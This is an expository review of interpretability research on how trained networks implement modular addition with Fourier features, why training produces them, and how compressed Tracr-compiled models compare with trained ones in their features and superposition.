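Both algorithms also require a circular embedding, which most of the trained networks lacked by Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion. Of their one-layer transformers, 34% met it, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or in looping three-dimensional curves. A looping curve can still consist of waves at several frequencies, so these networks may use Fourier features in some other arrangement. Researchers later proposed theories intended to explain the different arrangements together.

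### The same products in an image generator

If training tends to produce this kind of arithmetic, other architectures should learn it too. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, looked for it in a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. The model received pictures of two letters and had to generate the letter for their sum modulo 23, where A stands for 0 and W for 22. Kim and colleagues kept each pair and its reverse in the same data split, so the model could not answer 3 + 6 from having seen 6 + 3.

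In the simpler version of the task, each letter always had the same picture. The model had one transformer layer with three positions, one for each given letter and one for the result. The attention scores and copied values varied with the numbers at four of the eleven possible frequencies (1, 3, 7 and 9). At the input to the feed-forward layer, waves that depended on only one number had largely disappeared, and products such as cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*) dominated.

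Other functions of two numbers also contain products, so products alone would not prove that the model adds. Nanda and colleagues could find the directions to examine from the weights for each possible answer, but an image generator has no such weights, so Kim and colleagues estimated them from the model's activity when the result position already held the correct letter. The products along these directions had the signs the identities require and nearly equal sizes, for example 138,910 and −139,849 for the cosine at frequency 1. They explained between 87% and 96% of the variance at the four frequencies and at most 1% at any other.

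The products are present before the feed-forward layer applies its nonlinear function, so attention seems to have formed them, as in the clock algorithm. However, the evidence for this circuit comes from fitting waves, which is weaker evidence than an ablation.

A harder version of the task used 256 pictures of each letter and generated the result in 50 steps. The model needed an extra feed-forward layer before the attention to sort the pictures into letters, and it reached 94% accuracy on pairs of numbers not in its training data. Its activity was concentrated on five frequencies at the start of generation and spread out over the later steps.

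Kim and colleagues also placed a wrong letter, partly covered by noise, in the result position at different steps. The model could correct it early on, but never from step 20 onwards. With other moduli and with Japanese characters, the model stopped correcting errors close to the step at which the frequencies dispersed most abruptly (*R*² = 0.84). This is a correlation, but it links the waves to a period in which the model can still do the sum.

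### Rotation as a candidate primitive

The clock algorithm does not match the compiled lookup table, but it is still a composition of a few steps. The network encodes each number as an angle, adds the angles, compares the result with every candidate answer and adds up the scores. A defender of explanations based on composing primitives could therefore argue that the mismatch shows only that RASP's library lacks rotation as a primitive.

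There is some support for the reply. The same steps occur at several frequencies within one network, in networks with different random starts, and apparently in a diffusion model. RASP does not even exclude them, since, as Lindner and colleagues note, it allows arbitrary elementwise operations. After fetching the two numbers, a program could continue like this, with one such block for each frequency:

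```
cos_sum = cos(w*first)*cos(w*second) - sin(w*first)*sin(w*second)
sin_sum = sin(w*first)*cos(w*second) + cos(w*first)*sin(w*second)
```

But this freedom also weakens the reply. If any elementwise function counts as a primitive, addition modulo *p* does too, and the original three-line program already accounts for the trained network's answers. It would account equally well for the answers of the lookup table, the clock algorithm and the pizza algorithm, so it would not explain how any of them adds. A match with a library is informative only if the library excludes some functions.

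When a primitive is added to the library also matters. Researchers proposed rotation after finding it in networks trained on modular addition, so those networks can't be used to test whether it belongs in the library. Kim and colleagues' study comes closer to a test, because they knew in advance from the identities which products to look for. But their task is also modular addition, and adding modulo *p* has the same structure as rotating a regular polygon with *p* sides. A network might learn rotations because the task consists of them. A rotation component would be better evidence that the primitive is reusable if it appeared in a network trained on another task, or if a single network used it for two purposes.

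The clock's attention heads also move information and multiply in one operation, whereas RASP separates the two, so the mismatch is more than a missing library entry. To describe the clock accurately, a library would need a primitive for attention with graded weights, or a rotation primitive that spans attention and MLP layers.

The pizza algorithm, by contrast, uses attention in a way that RASP can express, since fixed equal weights are an ordinary `aggregate`. But it only approximates a rotation. A true rotation preserves length, so at frequency 1 it would give the answer 2 a score of 1 for both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 modulo 7. The pizza algorithm gives scores of 1 and 0.22. An explanation that treats rotation as the primitive would predict most of the pizza algorithm's answers correctly but miss the pairs on which a single circle fails.

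## Why training on modular addition yields Fourier features, and how far solutions vary

A wide enough network could correctly add every pair of numbers modulo *p* with a lookup table, as the compiled model does, but the trained networks that researchers have analyzed use angles. Since 2023, several groups have tried to prove why training produces this method, and others have compared many trained networks to see whether they all use the same algorithm.

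### The largest margin for weights of a given size

One explanation starts from the *margin*, the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. A network's margin on a dataset is its smallest margin on any example. Doubling all the weights raises the margin without changing any answers, so a fair comparison must fix the total size of the weights. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that in one simple type of network, only Fourier features achieve the largest possible margin.

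Their networks have one hidden layer and no attention or biases, take *a* and *b* as one-hot vectors, and square each hidden unit's input instead of applying ReLU. A hidden unit has a weight *u*(*a*) for each first number, *v*(*b*) for each second number and *w*(*c*) for each candidate answer. It adds (*u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*))² *w*(*c*) to the score of *c*. The proof assumes that *p* is a prime above 2, that the training data contain all *p*² pairs, and that there are at least 4(*p* − 1) hidden units. It also uses an unusual measure of size, the cube root of the sum of the cubed lengths of the hidden units' weight vectors. Under these conditions, every network with the largest margin has two properties:

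- In each active hidden unit, *u*, *v* and *w* are cosine waves with the same frequency and amplitude, and the phase of *w* is the sum of the phases of *u* and *v*.
- Each of the (*p* − 1)/2 possible frequencies occurs in at least one hidden unit.

Each hidden unit uses a single frequency because spreading its weights over several would reduce its contribution to the average margin. When the phases are well aligned, that contribution is proportional to the sum, over frequencies, of the product of the amplitudes of *u*, *v* and *w*. If all three have amplitude 1 at one frequency and 0 elsewhere, the sum is 1. Splitting the same squared length equally between two frequencies reduces each amplitude to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, so the sum falls to 0.71.

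Morwani and colleagues also built a lookup table in the same type of network, with two hidden units for each pair of numbers. Each input counts as 1 if it matches its number in the pair and 0 if it doesn't. One unit squares the sum of these two values and the other subtracts the square of their difference, so the result is 4 if both inputs match and 0 otherwise. The table answers every pair correctly, but even when its input and output weights are balanced as well as possible, the Fourier solution's margin is about 0.71√*p* times the table's, or about six times at *p* = 71. Unlike a unit in the table, which helps with only one pair, each Fourier unit helps with many.

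By the same calculation, the Fourier solution would have a smaller advantage if the training data omitted some pairs. A table that stores 30% of the pairs uses 30% of the units, so for weights of the same total size its margin on those pairs is more than three times as large. At *p* = 113, this would cut the Fourier solution's advantage from a factor of 7.6 to 2.3. Studies of grokking usually train on such a subset, which the theorem does not cover.

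The theorem also describes the best network, which gradient descent may not find. To connect the two, Morwani and colleagues use an earlier result that the network with the lowest total loss has nearly the largest margin if training adds a very small penalty on the size of the weights. In their experiments with *p* = 71 and 500 hidden units, gradient descent approached the predicted margin, and almost all of each unit's power lay at one frequency. In a ReLU network with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the share at one frequency was typically around 90%. But both networks were too small for the lookup table, which needs 10,082 hidden units at this modulus. Only the theorem therefore supports the claim that training would avoid the table in a network large enough to hold it.

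### Competition between frequencies

Random starting weights contain every frequency in some amount. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how each hidden unit gets from this mixture to a single wave. The networks it studies also have one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, but each unit uses the same weights for both numbers. The networks are trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss.

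For each frequency in a hidden unit, let *α* be the amplitude of the input weights and *β* that of the output weights. Let *D* be the misalignment, twice the input phase minus the output phase. When the weights are small, these quantities change approximately as follows:

```
growth of α = 2p · α · β · cos D
growth of β = p · α² · cos D
change in D = −p · (4β − α²/β) · sin D
```

No other frequency or hidden unit appears in these equations, so at first every frequency in every unit grows independently. If two frequencies start with equal amplitudes but misalignments of 0.2 and 1.5 radians, the cosines are 0.98 and 0.07, so the better-aligned frequency starts growing 14 times as fast. Larger amplitudes then speed up both growth and alignment, and the gap widens until one frequency dominates. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the starting weights determine which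 frequency dominates.

The proof covers squared activations, all *p*² training pairs and the early stage of training, when the network still gives every answer nearly the same probability. If all frequencies start with equal amplitudes, the probability that the least misaligned one dominates approaches 1 as *p* grows. With ordinary random initialization, the amplitudes differ, and in simulations a larger starting amplitude also helped a frequency dominate.

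He and colleagues checked the outcome in a network with *p* = 23 and 512 ReLU hidden units. Each of the 512 units settled on a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 possible frequencies. Each unit's output phase was twice its input phase, as the equations predict. To see whether the theory of squares applies to ReLU, they replaced the activation function after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares or absolute values but fell to about 4% with cubes or no activation function. ReLU is half the input plus half its absolute value, and the half-input terms cancel across units with evenly spread phases. However, training with squares from the start was often unstable because a few well-aligned units outgrew the rest.

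A network that uses all frequencies at equal strength produces output close to that of a lookup table. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the right answer is 2, which gets a relative score of 2.5, while most wrong answers get −1. The wrong answers 6 and 5 get 0.75 because they equal 3 + 3 and 6 + 6 modulo 7. The compiled table would give all wrong answers the same score, so these two higher scores can be used to tell the networks apart from their outputs.

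### Learning features one at a time

Hidden units cannot stay independent for long, because each one that grows changes the errors left for the others to correct. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe this later interaction. Networks with very small starting weights often have a loss curve like a staircase, with long plateaus and sudden drops. Kunin and colleagues approximate it by repeating two steps:

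1. Hidden units that are still close to zero (*dormant* units) each turn towards the direction in which their output best matches the remaining error. The active units stay at their current optimum.
2. When the first dormant unit has grown large enough to affect the output, it becomes active. All active units then adjust together until the loss stops falling, which leaves a new error for the next round.

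The steps separate because a tiny weight vector turns much faster than it grows. With squared activations, the turning rate is proportional to the vector's length, and the growth rate is proportional to the length squared. At a length of 0.01, the turning rate is roughly 100 times the growth rate.

Kunin and colleagues' method predicts that networks trained on modular addition learn Fourier features in decreasing order of the magnitude of the input encoding's Fourier coefficients. One-hot codes have coefficients of equal magnitude at every frequency, so the method predicts no order for them, and the order must depend on the starting weights, as in He and colleagues' account. However, the two accounts use different loss functions. Kunin and colleagues have also proved that their approximation converges to true gradient descent only for a much simpler kind of linear network.

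### Where the waves come from, and when a network memorises

The analysis by He and colleagues begins by rewriting the weights as waves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that this presupposes the connection between waves and modular addition, and they derive it from the training data instead. For a fixed *a*, the sum is always *b* moved *a* places around the circle, so the table that pairs each *b* with its sum is a shift. Shifts can be applied in any order with the same result, and matrices with this property share a set of patterns that each matrix only multiplies by a number. For shifts around a circle, those patterns are the Fourier waves. Wang and colleagues show that the leading terms of the gradient early in training depend on the data through these shifts, so each wave evolves separately.

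The objection is only partly fair. Any set of weights can be written as a sum of waves, so rewriting them this way assumes nothing about where training leads. He and colleagues proved the part that needed proof, which is that the waves do not interact. But the derivation from shifts explains why they don't, and it can suggest in advance which patterns to look for in other tasks. Wang and colleagues report finding the predicted frequency in networks trained on XOR.

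Their experiments also show that modular addition does not by itself make a network generalise. They trained on 80% of the pairs, replaced 10% of the training labels with random numbers, and varied only the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled pairs | Randomly labelled pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | memorised | 0% accuracy |
| 0.0001 | learned | memorised | almost 100% accuracy |
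| 0.0005 | learned | forgotten | good generalisation |
| 0.001 | training fails | training fails | training fails |

Wang and colleagues explain this as a threshold. A hidden unit survives only if one of its frequencies grows faster than the decay shrinks it, and most units shrink to zero. In their measurements, the units that grew had most of their power at one frequency, and the correctly labelled pairs drove most of that growth.

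A network can memorise its training pairs without building a table like the compiler's, which has one hidden unit per pair. He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the pairs and examined it just after it had memorised them. It failed on every test pair except those whose reverse was in the training data, which it got right because its design treats *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* alike. Yet its hidden units already favoured single frequencies, with noise at the others. Weight decay later removed the noise, and accuracy on new pairs rose.

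The training loss may give little sign of this change. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, point out that the margin theorem describes the final solution but not when it forms. They trained 20 ReLU networks with *p* = 31 and 512 hidden units, using an update rule with fixed-length steps. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to at least 90%, and the share of hidden activity that depended only on *a* + *b* rose from about 2% to 12%. Even a maximum-margin network reaches only 40%, because squaring also produces waves in *a* − *b*, 2*a* and 2*b*. This update rule is uncommon, so the result proves that such a plateau can occur but doesn't show that it is typical.

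### One abstract algorithm for many architectures

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that trained networks all combine their waves by one scheme, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, the remainders of a number from 0 to 90 after division by 7 and by 13 determine the number. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a *coset*, a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number is in both sets.

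A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues introduce *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that are neighbours on the circle for one frequency. Modulo 7, the numbers next to 2 are 1 and 3 at frequency 1, and 5 and 6 at frequency 2. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {5, 2, 6} share only 2. On this view, each frequency narrows the answer to a neighbourhood, and the output layer finds the number that the neighbourhoods have in common. McCracken and colleagues prove that if the input to a first-layer ReLU unit is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* with the same frequency, the unit is active only on approximate cosets. Units in later layers respond to combinations of these sets.

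The scheme also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose a network picks *m* frequencies at random and gives them equal weight, so that the right answer scores *m*. McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer leads every other by more than *δm*, with probability at least *ρ*, if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(*π*/*δ*) − 1)

where *n* is the modulus. For *n* = 113, a probability of 95% and a lead of 10% of the maximum score, six frequencies are enough. A modulus ten times as large needs only eight. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied at this modulus used five, and with equal weights those five would give a lead of 48%, far more than the theorem guarantees.

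A calculation by He and colleagues illustrates the benefit of additional frequencies. They hand-set the weights of a network with *p* = 23 and 128 hidden units and varied only the number of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and about 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight. McCracken and colleagues found that trained networks rarely rely on a single frequency.

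McCracken and colleagues compared feed-forward networks and transformers with one to four layers, including the fixed-attention and learned-attention designs of Zhong and colleagues. The moduli included primes, powers of two and other composite numbers, and spanned several orders of magnitude. The number of frequencies learned grew with the modulus, following a logarithmic curve very closely. The exception was a network with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer, which learned every frequency, as the margin theorem requires. Adding either a trained embedding or another layer sharply reduced the number. This may be because all hidden units receive input from the same embedding, so a frequency that is weak there is weak for every unit.

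The small number of frequencies is good evidence against a lookup table, which would not be expected to use only a few waves. It is weaker evidence for a single algorithm, because clocks and pizzas both combine a handful of frequencies. The theorem also leaves out the pizza's distance factor. Despite such differences, McCracken and colleagues treat clocks and pizzas as two implementations of one abstract algorithm, much as two programs can implement the same search with different data structures.

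### Discs and tori instead of clocks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock and the pizza also represent numbers in the same way. They grouped all hidden units that share a frequency and examined the shape formed by the units' inputs (before ReLU) over every pair of numbers.

The clock algorithm should produce a circle, and the pizza algorithm, which adds the two embeddings, should produce a filled disc. If the network keeps the two angles separate, the shape is a torus (the surface of a ring), which needs four dimensions here. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that when each unit's input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, the phases determine the shape. Equal phases for *a* and *b* give a disc and independent phases give a torus, but the clock's circle cannot occur.

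They tested this at modulus 59 with principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variance. For one frequency in each of four networks, the results were:

| How the network combines the two embeddings | Variance explained | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Adds them directly | over 99% by two components | disc |
| Fixed attention, the "pizza" | over 99% by two components | disc |
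| Learned attention, the "clock" | over 99% by two components | disc |
| Places them end to end | about 25% by each of four components | torus |

Zhong and colleagues had already published the two attention models, so the comparison does not depend on new training runs. The hidden units in the supposed clock were also most active when *a* and *b* were close together. Zhong and colleagues had considered this dependence on distance typical of pizzas. After a wider analysis of hundreds of circuits, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

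This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. Two of its attention heads formed products of waves, which a disc or torus of this kind does not contain, and its output layer read waves in *a* + *b* that were too pure to include the pizza's distance factor. A ReLU layer without biases doubles its output when its input doubles, so it would keep that factor if it worked from a single disc. Biases, or hidden units that mix several frequencies, could remove the factor after a disc has formed. Measuring the shape for each of the network's five frequencies would show whether it started from discs. Until then, the study gives good reason to doubt that learned attention usually produces a clock, but not enough to conclude that it never does.

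### Two readings of permutation networks

A similar dispute concerns networks that learn to compose permutations, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Here the counterpart of a frequency is a *representation*, which assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to composing permutations. Chughtai and colleagues, whose findings Morwani and colleagues set out to explain, concluded that networks multiply these matrices and give the highest score to the composition of the two input permutations. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained under the same conditions and concluded that the networks used cosets instead.

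The same weights can fit both the coset description and the representation description. Consider the 24 permutations that move object 1 to place 2. They form a coset, and a hidden unit that responds only to them is a coset detector. But a permutation can also be written as a matrix of 0s and 1s that records where each object goes, and one entry of that matrix is 1 exactly when object 1 moves to place 2. Once their average is subtracted, the unit's weights lie entirely within one representation. Multiplying two such matrices also involves the same checks as the coset description, namely whether one permutation moves an object to some intermediate place and the other moves it on from there.

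Morwani and colleagues extended their margin theorem to groups that include the permutations of up to five objects. They proved that each hidden unit in a network with the largest margin uses a single representation, and found that hidden units in trained networks with squared activations did too. A coset detector can also use a single representation, so the theorem doesn't show which team is right. McCracken and colleagues say the coset result supports their own scheme, because every exact coset is also an approximate one. Beyond modular addition, however, they present universality as an untested conjecture.

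### A systematic departure with several implementations

Trained networks appear to differ systematically from the compiled lookup table, provided that training favours small weights. Storing each answer separately takes larger weights for the same margin, and this disadvantage grows with the modulus. Fourier features also appear across random starts, moduli and architectures. But the strongest proofs assume squared activations and a complete set of training pairs, and the runs without weight decay show that a network can fit its training data without learning to add.

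Whether trained networks learn one algorithm or several depends on the level of description. Most of these networks combine a few frequencies and choose the answer on which those frequencies agree. That description is specific enough to exclude the table, but it doesn't specify how a network combines the two numbers at each frequency. The method varies even if natural clocks turn out not to exist, because a network that forms a torus keeps the two angles separate, while one that forms a disc has already added their waves.

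## Compressed compiled models and measured superposition

Every Tracr model is large for what it does because no two variables share dimensions, and the lookup table for modular addition is an extreme case. A trained network has to fit its variables into a fixed width, so some of its differences from a compiled model could come from lack of space rather than a different algorithm. Lindner and colleagues explored this by using gradient descent to compress compiled models.

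### Shrinking the residual stream with one matrix

The method adds a single matrix, *W*, with a row for each of the *D* dimensions of the compiled residual stream and a column for each of the *d* dimensions of a smaller one. *W* compresses what each layer writes to the stream, and its transpose expands the stream when a layer reads from it. All layers share the same *W*. The compiler's own weights stay frozen, so gradient descent can change only how the model stores its variables.

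Each row of *W* is the direction in which the smaller stream stores one of the original features. Features with overlapping rows interfere with each other, and a feature whose row shrinks to zero disappears.

The loss has two parts:

```
loss    = L_out + L_layer
L_layer = sum over layers i of (h_i(x) − ĥ_i(x))²
```

`L_out` compares the final outputs of the two models, using cross-entropy if the output is a category and squared error if it is a number. In `L_layer`, h_i(x) is the output of layer *i* in the compiled model for the input *x*, and ĥ_i(x) is the same layer's output in the compressed model. `L_layer` penalises a compressed model whose layer outputs differ from the compiled model's, even if its final answers are right. Lindner and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight and found that other weightings led to similar results.

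They first compressed a model that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A feed-forward layer marks each "x" in a variable called `is_x`, and an attention head averages the marks. The compiled model uses 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for `is_x` and the answer. They could compress it to 6 dimensions with essentially no loss of performance, but no further.

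Lindner and colleagues examined the features in a version compressed to 8 dimensions. The input feature for "x", the variable `is_x` and the answer had mostly separate dimensions. The features for the tokens a, b and c were gone, since the program never distinguishes between those tokens. The position features had overlapping directions. The input feature for "x" and `is_x`, which carry nearly the same information, also overlapped somewhat. At the same size, principal component analysis, which keeps the directions where activity varies most, kept less useful directions because it ignores which features the program uses.

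### A new code for the destination

The compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the compiled model. The average cosine similarity between them stayed at around 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37°. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1.

Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to each token's destination, `target_pos`, which the compiled model stores as a one-hot vector. The compressed model used only one dimension for `target_pos`, which suggests that it had switched to a numerical encoding. This can happen even though the layers are frozen, because *W* determines where each one-hot code ends up in the residual stream. If *W* maps the codes for 0, 1 and 2 to successive points along a line, a layer can still write one-hot vectors while the residual stream holds a single number.

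It is less clear how the frozen attention head then finds the right token. A head's score is linear in the key, so if the destination is stored as a magnitude along one direction, the score can only rise or fall steadily as that magnitude grows. A query could then give the highest score to destination 0 or 2, but never to 1. A score such as 2*ij* − *j*² would work, because for a query *i* it is highest at the destination *j* = *i*, but *j*² needs its own direction. Perhaps the head gets the missing information from other variables at the same position, such as the token itself. Lindner and colleagues inferred the new encoding from the layers' outputs. A stronger test would be to change the stored magnitude and see whether the token moves.

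The change of encoding alone makes compressed models unsuitable as test cases for interpretability methods. If a method correctly reported that the compressed sorter stores destinations as magnitudes, it would be scored as wrong against the compiler's labels. The encoding changed even though most of the weights were frozen and the loss penalised every departure from the compiled layers. Ordinary training has neither restriction, so there is even less reason to expect a trained network to use the compiler's encodings.

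A change of encoding is enough to lower the similarity, so the low value is not evidence of a new algorithm. Compression also doesn't change how the work is divided among the model's components. *InterpBench* (2024), which introduces a set of transformers for evaluating interpretability methods, notes that components made up entirely of zeros remain after compression. The compressed sorter is therefore closer to a trained network in its encodings, but it still has the program's layers, including the idle one.

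### Why sparse features can share dimensions

Lindner and colleagues attribute the overlapping position features to *sparsity*: each feature is zero on most inputs. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. A network with five features and two dimensions kept only the two most important features when the features were dense, but when they were sparse, it stored more than two in overlapping directions.

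The simplest case is two features, *a* and *b*, in one dimension. The network can store *a* − *b*, then read *a* from the positive part and *b* from the negative part. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0, it stores 0.8 and recovers both correctly. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5, it stores 0.3 and gets both wrong. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 0.25% of inputs, whereas a network that kept only *a* would get *b* wrong on 5%. If both features are always active, sharing the dimension always fails, and it is better to keep one.

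The readout also has to be nonlinear. When only *a* is active, ReLU removes the negative reading for *b*. A purely linear network would keep that interference, and Elhage and colleagues explain that such a network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. They caution that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

Researchers nevertheless often assume that trained networks rely on superposition. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) describe it in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* as a central idea of mechanistic interpretability, but add that most studies have used idealised features that are sparse and uncorrelated. Adler and Shavit report in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that researchers increasingly see superposition as the key to the efficiency of large models. They prove that, for a broad class of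 problems, computing *m* features in superposition requires at least on the order of √(*m* log *m*) neurons. This lower bound is far below *m*, so it does not rule out extensive sharing of neurons between features.

To test whether superposition distinguishes trained networks from compiled ones on every task, researchers need a way to count unlabelled features in the trained networks.

### Counting effective features

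Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues propose such a count in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025). They first train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network, on the activations of one layer. It converts the layer's *N* activations into a longer list of non-negative features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Training balances accurate reconstruction against a penalty on the features' total activity.

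They then add up each feature's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all features. This gives each feature a share *p*, and the shares sum to 1. The remaining steps are:

```
H = −(sum of p · ln p over all features)
F = exp(H)
ψ = F / N
```

*H* is the Shannon entropy of the shares, and *F* is the number of *effective features*. Bereska and colleagues interpret *F* as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. They define superposition as a ratio ψ above 1, which means the layer holds more features than it can store separately.

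If four features have 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of the activity, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.916 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 1.194, and exp(1.194) is 3.30. The total is below 4 because the two weaker features count for less than the two stronger ones. The table compares this case with a more even one and a less even one.

| Shares of activity | *F* | ψ in a layer of 4 dimensions | ψ in a layer of 2 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
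| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 3.30 | 0.82 | 1.65 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.18 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Bereska and colleagues checked the method on 100 toy networks of the kind that Elhage and colleagues had studied, each with 20 features and 5 neurons. The results correlated closely (*r* = 0.94) with values calculated directly from the networks' weights. The method can also return ratios far above 1, so the formula does not guarantee a low ratio for other networks. The paper reports about 20 effective features per neuron in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, though a count it gives elsewhere for this layer implies about 11.

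### Reversal and sorting at the lossless limit

Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to models that reverse or sort lists of up to five tokens, using five symbols. They compared full-size compiled models, compressed versions of them, and transformers with matching architectures trained from scratch. They compressed the models using Lindner and colleagues' method but added a ReLU, which can filter out small amounts of interference and so, if anything, made superposition easier.

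The compiled reversal model has 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, a ratio of roughly 0.3. Tracr's rules make it easy to see why so much of the space is redundant. The library program first subtracts each index from the length and then subtracts 1 in a separate step. The 45 dimensions are made up as follows:

| Contents | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Tokens, with the marker and padding | 7 |
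| Indices | 5 |
| Constant 1 | 1 |
| Attention weight on the marker | 1 |
| Length | 6 |
| Length minus index | 10 |
| Length minus index, minus 1 | 10 |
| Output | 5 |

Twenty dimensions hold two variables that always differ by exactly 1. A network that stored only one of them would lose nothing.

The transformers trained from scratch matched the compiled ones on this measure, with about 12 effective features on reversal and about 10 on sorting. As the compressed models shrank, the ratio rose towards 1 but did not pass it. Once the number of dimensions had fallen to the number of effective features, removing more dimensions reduced the effective features in step, and performance got worse and finally collapsed. Bereska and colleagues found no size at which a model worked by storing more effective features than it had dimensions.

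The compressed sorter suggests how a model can shrink without superposition. Changing `target_pos` from a one-hot to a numerical encoding replaces several features with one, which lowers *F* along with *N*. Dropping unused tokens also lowers both. Both changes remove waste, which is plentiful in compiled models.

However, two networks could each have 12 effective features and share none of them. Bereska and colleagues stress that *F* describes the range of signals inside a layer, not the number of distinct computational primitives. The matching feature counts therefore remove one supposed difference between compiled and trained networks, but they don't support the claim that the trained networks run the RASP program.

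### Is sparsity the reason?

Bereska and colleagues think the ratio stays at or below 1 because sequence operations need mostly the same features on every input. If most features are active most of the time, they interfere with each other too often to share dimensions. The compiled reversal model fits this explanation fairly well. By the last layer, each position has a token, an index, a length, two differences, an output, the constant and the marker's weight, so about 8 of its 45 dimensions are active whatever the input.

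But the explanation is hard to reconcile with Lindner and colleagues' view that the position features are sparse because no two occur together. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a feature. After losing three tokens, the token-fraction model had up to 11 of its original features left in 8 dimensions, which is superposition if each compiled dimension counts as a feature. The entropy measure might well give a total below 8, since the program uses the indices only to tell earlier positions from later ones.

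The harm from sharing dimensions also depends on the number of symbols. With five symbols, each token feature is active at about one position in five, but with a thousand it would be active at one in a thousand, and sharing would do much less harm. Behrens and colleagues' histogram networks, which had 32 symbols, could count perfectly with fewer dimensions than symbols. So the result for reversal and sorting at this size does not carry over to algorithmic tasks in general. *InterpBench* likewise omits a study of superposition on the grounds that models with a single task have too few features to show it.

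A rival explanation is the compression loss. In a 2026 forum post, Linda and Phil argue that squared error gives a network no incentive to use superposition. Suppose exactly one of three features is active, with the value 1, and the network has two dimensions. If it stores two features separately and ignores the third, its squared error is 1 on a third of inputs and 0 on the rest, an average of 1/3. If it spreads the three directions evenly around a circle, the best linear readout gives 2/3 for the active feature and −1/3 for each of the others. The squared error is then 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9, again 1/3. They acknowledge that their general argument is incomplete, but they also cite experiments in which other loss functions produced superposition and squared error did not.

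This objection is relevant to the compressed models because Bereska and colleagues gave the squared error between layers a weight of 1 and the error in the outputs a weight of only 0.01. But it is not decisive, because Linda and Phil assume a linear readout. Elhage and colleagues did get superposition from a weighted squared error when the readout had a ReLU, as it does in this compression. The objection also doesn't explain the results for networks trained from scratch, if their training rewarded only correct outputs. Repeating the compression with most of the weight on the outputs and a larger vocabulary would help distinguish the two explanations.

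Researchers can also mistakenly infer superposition, because good performance with few neurons is not enough to establish it. One toy model appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the model was mixing its inputs through a noisy residual stream, which could account for its apparent success.

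### How far to trust the count

Bereska and colleagues call each of these findings a "preliminary, exploratory analysis" and present the measure as their main contribution. The evidence on compiled programs covers only two tasks at one size, with five trials and measurements from the final layer alone. An earlier layer, where the model is still computing where each token should go, might give a different ratio.

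The paper's use of this result is also partly circular. Compression was meant to produce known amounts of superposition for checking the measure. When the ratio stopped at 1, the paper treated this as indirect evidence that the measure tracks real limits on capacity. But the same observation cannot fully support both the measure and the claim that these tasks resist superposition. The collapse in performance is more independent evidence because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

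The count depends on how researchers set up the autoencoder. In tests on another task, when the penalty on activity was weak, the count kept growing with the number of possible features because the autoencoder split single features into several. A very strong penalty suppressed features altogether. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings rather than relying on absolute counts, although they suggest that the counts of 12 and 10 may be meaningful because performance fell at the same point.

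Features that always occur together cause the opposite error. The two differences in the reversal program rise and fall together, so an autoencoder can represent each pair of values with one feature. This is reasonable for measuring information, but it hides that the program has two variables.

Fourier features are a particular problem because the measure assumes each feature is a single direction. A number stored as an angle traces a circle, which takes two dimensions. An autoencoder whose features cannot be negative needs at least three directions to reach every part of that circle. If all three were equally active, the ratio would be 1.5 even though there is no interference.

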